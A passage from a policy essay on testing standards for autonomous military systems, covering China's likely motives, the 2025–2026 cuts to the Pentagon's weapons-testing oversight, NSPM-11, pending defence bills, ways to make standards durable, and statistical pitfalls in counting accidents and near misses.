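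### Self-interest and suspicion

Rivals may test because they want weapons that work. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so its commanders can learn little about new equipment from recent combat and must rely on trials. China's leaders also have a political reason to test because, as Lonergan notes, they see AI's risks partly as risks to the regime and the Communist Party. If this explanation is right, an American standard matters mainly as a source of methods for Chinese engineers.

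Self-interest can also discourage lengthy testing. Liao told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act faster than its adversaries. A commander who values speed above all may think a 300-day test would give the enemy an advantage.

The other explanation is that rivals regard American standards as propaganda, or as an attempt to write the rules while the United States is ahead. Shoker and colleagues describe China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 as a response to the Political Declaration. The initiative is mostly about civilian AI, and on military AI it mainly repeats China's call for major countries to be prudent, so it looks more like an attempt to compete with the declaration than an attempt to match its standards.

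American conduct has given sceptics in Beijing reasons to doubt Washington's interest in safety, and a Chinese officer could easily conclude that the aim is to slow China down. The United States asked others to endorse its declaration in 2023 and then declined to endorse the summit document in 2026. While in Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to VOA. Three days before he met Xi, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips.

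But China has accepted some American proposals. It agreed to the nuclear statement in 2024 and to the incident channel in 2026. In both cases the United States negotiated with China directly and accepted a short text. China has been much less willing to join dozens of American allies in endorsing a document that the United States wrote alone.

The two explanations are compatible because they concern different behaviour. A rival may test its weapons out of self-interest but refuse, out of suspicion, to sign an American text about testing. Whether a rival signs therefore does not show whether it tests carefully.

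The owner of the vessel in the strait should therefore look for evidence that the rival is testing its robot boats, such as satellite pictures of them running at dusk in bad weather, or papers by the rival's engineers on lost radio links. This evidence would not show that the rival was copying the owner's standard, but the sailors in the strait would be safer because of the testing, whether or not it was.

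## Keeping the standard under pressure and judging whether it works

A state that leaves an arms control treaty usually has to give the other parties several months' notice. The owner of the vessel in the strait could abandon its testing standard in an afternoon. It could do so without repealing the text, for example by dismissing half the testers and rushing the rest.

The United States in 2025 and 2026 is the best public example of a standard under this kind of pressure. Its directive on autonomous weapons remained in place, though an update was due. Meanwhile, the Trump administration shrank the office that checks weapons tests, told reviewers to work faster and gave officials new power to set rules aside, though it also ordered some new safeguards.

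### Fewer people to check the tests

The American military services run most of their own weapons tests. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether those tests are realistic and reports to the defence secretary and Congress. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), Congress created the testing office in 1983, after rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun failed its tests.

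In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its civilian posts to 30. Counts of the earlier total range from 89 to 126. By January 2026 the number had risen to 45, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office. The naval team, which would probably oversee an American version of the vessel in the strait, fell from 15 posts to 6 and then rose to 8. The remaining staff told the auditors that they had taken on more programmes, some in fields they did not know. For about two months they also had trouble getting test data, because the contractor that stored it had to stop work.

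The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because some had finished testing or ended. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office covered only 15 of roughly 110 projects on a fast-track route for new weapons. The office's staff feared that the services could use this route to avoid legally required tests.

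The *Fact Sheet* from POGO, a watchdog group, explains that the law requires oversight of programmes above certain cost thresholds and of others that officials designate. But a cheap robot boat can start a war as easily as a destroyer can. A standard meant to prevent escalation should therefore base oversight on where a weapon operates and what it can attack, regardless of its cost.

Hegseth said in his order that the office did redundant and nonessential work that slowed the fielding of weapons, and he projected savings of $300 million a year. In a speech that November he said the Pentagon meant to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". The trade-off is real, since troops can die while they wait for a defence against drones. The cut may also do less harm than it appears to. In Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025),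 some former officials said it might weaken second opinions without affecting safety. GAO found that the changes streamlined some processes. It warned of a higher risk but did not confirm any case of a weapon reaching troops with an undetected fault.

Critics doubt the official reasons. Warren's office says that by May 2026 the Pentagon had given Congress no analysis to justify the cuts. Military Times' *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon* (2025) reports that several sources told Defense News one motive was the test office's plan to oversee Golden Dome, the administration's missile defence project. If the sources are right, the cuts removed scrutiny from a system that could cause escalation. Under Secretary Emil Michael told senators in May 2026 that Golden Dome has an autonomous element and might destroy a Chinese missile within 90 seconds of launch, according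 to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. The system would have to distinguish a missile from a rocket carrying a satellite in that time.

On 30 July 2026 the test office also removed 25 years of unclassified annual reports from its public website. The Pentagon said adversaries could use AI to combine details from them into profiles of American weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The worry is reasonable for future reports, but a capable rival had years to copy the old ones, and POGO has put an archive of them online. The removal mainly affects the credibility of American testing, because public reports of failures were among the few signs that the testers were independent.

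### Speed as the main goal

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 describes military AI as a race and concludes that "speed wins", according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The strategy created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows AI delivery. A law firm's summary, Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" that the strategy aims to eliminate.

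The waiver clause in the directive on autonomous weapons does not extend to its testing rules, but the directive is policy rather than statute, so on a plain reading the board could waive those rules too. It is not publicly known whether the board has used its power on the directive. Even so, a drafter should notice that a carefully limited waiver clause achieves little if a different office can set aside the whole document.

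The counter-drone memo of 28 September 2026 takes a similar approach to safety reviews. It requires officials to treat any delay in handling counter-drone requests as an operational risk (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). A spokesman for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force said it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat".

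Whether delay is the bigger risk depends on the place. At a base that drones attack every week, troops would face about four attacks without a new defence during a 30-day review. In the strait, where nobody has attacked the oil terminal for years, the same review would do little harm and might prevent a war. The memo mainly concerns bases and infrastructure inside the United States, where a mistaken shot is unlikely to hit a rival's forces.

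However, the rule could give reviewers anywhere an incentive to approve systems too quickly. Under it, a reviewer who takes three extra weeks has a delay on record, while one who approves a faulty system may hear nothing about it for years. A fairer rule would require reviewers to record both the risk of waiting and the risk of fielding the system as it is.

The memo also has useful provisions. The task force will keep a shared collection of hazard assessments and approved safety measures, so a team reviewing a jammer in Texas can learn from a team that reviewed it in Florida. Only systems that have passed their tests can get the memo's fastest approvals for connecting software to military networks.

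### Orders that point both ways

NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, orders the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It says that earlier administrations created "undue bureaucracy" and that competitors are using autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. It also requires all the AI that the forces and agencies adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and calls for rigorous testing.

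The memorandum's definitions are stricter than one might expect. It defines a controllable system as one whose operation people can monitor and correct, and a robust system as one that keeps performing in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". The vessel in the strait, which its developers tested only in daylight and calm water, would not have met the definition of robust at dusk in the rain. But the memorandum doesn't specify how robust a system must be, or mention how a rival might interpret the system's behaviour.

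The memorandum also gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing AI. Shared methods would make results easier to compare and careless tests harder to hide. But the work goes through the National Security Agency, so the methods may focus more on protecting models from tampering than on how a gunboat responds to fishermen. Officials may also classify the methods, and then a rival would learn nothing from them.

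*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, says the memorandum pays "lip service" to constitutional rights. That criticism is about civil liberties, but testing has a similar problem because the memorandum's orders to speed up are more specific than its orders to be careful. For instance, it requires procurement officials to ensure "rapid onboarding" of the most advanced models but sets no maximum failure rate.

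NSPM-11 shows how easily one president's rules can end. A single sentence in it rescinded President Joe Biden's October 2024 memorandum and its associated guidance, which had set minimum risk-management practices for high-impact uses of AI. Those rules lasted about 19 months. The new memorandum also requires a yearly review of the directive on autonomous weapons, and Michael told the senators that he expects the policy to change more often than in the past. Regular reviews keep a standard up to date, but they also give officials a chance to weaken it every year, and rivals may have to relearn the rules each time they change.

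The Pentagon's software instruction of August 2026 is a clearer gain for safety. According to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, the instruction requires a person to approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. It also tells the services to check that each AI-enabled capability meets its performance benchmarks before deployment and to keep monitoring those benchmarks in use. But the instruction encourages developers to use more AI, and human approval will protect less if they produce changes faster than people can read them.

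In September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. Its planners want it to be able to start work, a stage called initial operational capability, by 1 October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) lists milestones for career fields, talks with Congress and the choice of a commander, but none for testing. The memo is only one page long, so the omission is weak evidence that testing is being neglected.

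A single command could help safety, because one officer would be responsible for faults that no single service has to fix now. It could also harm safety if that officer, whose job is to field drones quickly, also decides whether they are ready. The government should therefore keep the testers outside the command and give them access to all of its accident data.

### The bills before Congress

Congress could use the defence authorisation bill for fiscal year 2027 to make parts of the American standard harder to drop. The Senate committee's draft would write the directive's senior review into law and require designs that let commanders exercise "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, report that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep people in authority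 over lethal force.

The phrase establishes who is to blame, which gives commanders a reason to ask for test results before they deploy a weapon. It doesn't make the weapon safer by itself. If nobody tested the vessel in the rain, an admiral can be fully responsible for four deaths she could not have foreseen.

According to Liang, the Senate draft would also bar AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's separate bill would go further and ban the use of AI in choosing nuclear targets. Senators Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin have introduced their own proposals on military AI. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, so it did not set out to slow the technology down.

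The draft would give the test office a new legal duty to ensure that these weapons work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

The House passed its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. That bill would create a programme for reporting AI incidents, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, and the Senate draft would similarly collect information on failures and near misses. Because both chambers want some form of incident reporting, it probably has a better chance of becoming law than the rules on human responsibility. The House bill also includes a framework for deploying AI models rapidly, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*.

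The Senate failed to open debate on its bill in July, and no final version had emerged by mid-November. Any bill that has not passed by early January lapses, and the new Congress would have to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers and have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon, according to Legal 500.

### Making a standard harder to abandon

A government has four main tools for making its standard last after it leaves office, and American experience shows how a successor can weaken each one.

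| Tool | How a later government can weaken it | A stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Keep the duty but cut the staff who carry it out | Write minimum staffing and publication dates into the law |
| Independent testers | Cut their budget or remove weapons from their list | Let the legislature set their budget and the testers choose what to examine |
| Reports to legislators | Send them late, incomplete or not at all | Withhold money or privileges until they arrive |
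| Time-limited waivers | Renew them repeatedly, or let another office waive the whole rule | Cap renewals and allow only one official to grant exceptions |

Statutes gave some protection in the American case. Hegseth could shrink the test office but could not abolish it, and the Barrier Removal Board cannot waive a duty that Congress has imposed. After the 2025 cuts, Congress also required the defence secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job. Warren's office says the Pentagon is not doing so. A specific figure would have worked better, because "enough" is as hard to enforce as "appropriate".

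A legislature could tie the testers' budget to spending on the weapons they test. The Pentagon has asked to raise the budget of its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group from $225 million to about $55 billion in one year. If testers received 0.1 percent of that budget, their funding would rise from $225,000 to about $55 million. Their funding would also fall if the weapons budget shrank, so this method would suit new weapons better than old ones that still need monitoring.

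Reports to legislators work best when someone can penalize officials for not reporting. A Senate committee requested GAO's audit, which revealed much that the Pentagon had not volunteered. Warren and a House member, whose party was in the minority, could only ask questions in their letter. The Senate bill is firmer, restricting some officials' travel until they meet set objectives, according to Field (2026) in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*.

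The administration has shown in NSPM-11 that it can write a strict waiver. The memorandum requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly act against its policy, and it limits any exception to one year. The head of the agency must report each exception to the White House in writing within 30 days and may not delegate the reporting. The 2023 directive sets no such time limit on waivers that let an autonomous weapon skip senior review.

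Standards can also fade without anyone deciding to weaken them. The Pentagon's council on responsible AI stopped meeting in late 2024, before the change of administration, and did not meet again until August 2025. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the division responsible for the council had filled 3 of its 10 posts by February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were unfinished that April. GAO recommended a formal charter that sets how often the council must meet. This is a small remedy, but it would make missed meetings easier to notice.

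### What to count

Before its standard takes effect, a navy should also choose the measures it will use to judge whether the standard is working, because officials who choose afterwards will tend to pick the ones that improved.

| Measure | Encouraging sign | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Waivers granted | Few, and most expire without renewal | Officials stop calling their exceptions waivers |
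| Systems rejected | Some, with reasons on record | Developers withdraw weak systems before the test |
| Near misses | Fewer for every 1,000 encounters | Crews stop reporting them |
| Repeat faults | None after engineers report a repair | Staff record an old fault under a new name |
| Rivals' statements | Officials refer to the published rules | Praise and criticism both cost little |
| Rivals' conduct | Crews keep their distance, and commanders call before reacting | Relations may have improved for other reasons |

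A minister should worry if testers never reject a system. Suppose one new system in five has a serious fault. If testers examine 20 systems and reject none, they are probably missing faults, because the chance that all 20 are sound is only about 1 percent.

Repeat faults are especially informative because they show whether the navy learns from earlier ones. The first time a vessel swerves at a patrol boat, the hazard may be new. If another vessel swerves for the same reason six months later, someone failed to repair the fault or to tell the rest of the fleet.

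Escalation is too rare to count, but the navy can record how its rival handles smaller incidents. After a vessel drifts across the line, for example, the rival's coastguard might telephone within ten minutes, or its warships might go on alert. More calls and fewer alerts would suggest that the rival has begun to assume a malfunction rather than an attack.

Outsiders can apply almost none of these measures to the United States, because waiver notices and senior review results are not public and the plans to collect near misses are not yet law. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows that the Pentagon has less capacity to check its tests, but it can't show whether American weapons have become more dangerous.

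### Why a good year proves little

Suppose a navy's weapons cause two serious accidents a year on average, and the accidents are independent of one another. When the average is λ, the chance of exactly k accidents in a year is

e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

With an average of two accidents a year (λ = 2), the chance of no accidents in a given year is 13.5 percent and the chance of exactly one is 27.1 percent. Even if nothing has improved, there is therefore a 41 percent chance of a year with one accident or none, so a minister who takes credit for such a year may only have been lucky.

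Bad luck can also mislead. If the standard halves the average from two accidents a year to one, there is still a 26 percent chance of two or more in the following year. Opponents could then say that the standard had changed nothing.

Detecting such a halving reliably would take about ten years. Without any improvement, the navy would expect 20 accidents in that time, and the chance of seeing 12 or fewer would be about 4 percent. If the standard had halved the accident rate, that chance would be 79 percent. The owner's systems in the earlier example caused one serious accident every five years, so the same comparison would take a century.

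Near misses can show whether the standard works much sooner because there are more of them. If a fleet averages 40 a year and then records 20, the probability of a count that low without any improvement is about 0.04 percent. If 40 is just the previous year's count and not a long-run average, the probability of a fall this large by chance is about 0.7 percent, so the fall is still strong evidence of a real decline.

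The calculation fails if near misses come in groups. Suppose a storm or a faulty update usually causes ten at once. Then 40 near misses represent only four independent events, and 20 represent two. If the average is four events a year, there is a 24 percent chance of two or fewer in a given year. Analysts should therefore count the separate causes as well as the total number of near misses.

They also need to know how often the vessels met other craft. Suppose a fleet had 40 near misses in 10,000 encounters one year, then spent more time in port the next year and had 20 in 4,000. The total halved, but the rate rose from 4 to 5 per 1,000 encounters, so the fleet had become slightly more dangerous.

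### When a safer force looks worse

A good standard usually makes crews report a larger share of their near misses, which can hide a fall in the actual number. Suppose a fleet has 100 near misses a year and crews report 30 percent of them, so headquarters receives 30 reports. If the standard cuts near misses to 60 and raises the reporting rate to 80 percent, headquarters receives 48. Reports have risen by 60 percent even though near misses have fallen by 40 percent.

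The opposite mistake, reading a drop in reports as an improvement in safety, is more dangerous. If an admiral ties captains' promotions to having fewer near misses, reports may fall from 40 to 20 within months while the vessels behave exactly as before. American civil aviation reduces underreporting by letting pilots report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which does not enforce the flying rules.

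Automatic recorders can count some near misses without relying on anyone's honesty or memory. If recorders on the fleet's gun locks log 60 stopped shots at harmless boats and crews reported 48 of them, the reporting rate is 80 percent. Analysts can use that rate to correct figures for near misses that no recorder can detect, such as an operator almost typing the wrong command. The correction is rough, since crews may be more willing to report a machine's error than their own.

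A navy that publishes its figures should include the reporting rate. Otherwise, newspapers and the rival's analysts could take a rise from 30 reports to 48 as proof that the navy's vessels are getting worse, and the next minister would have a reason to stop publishing.
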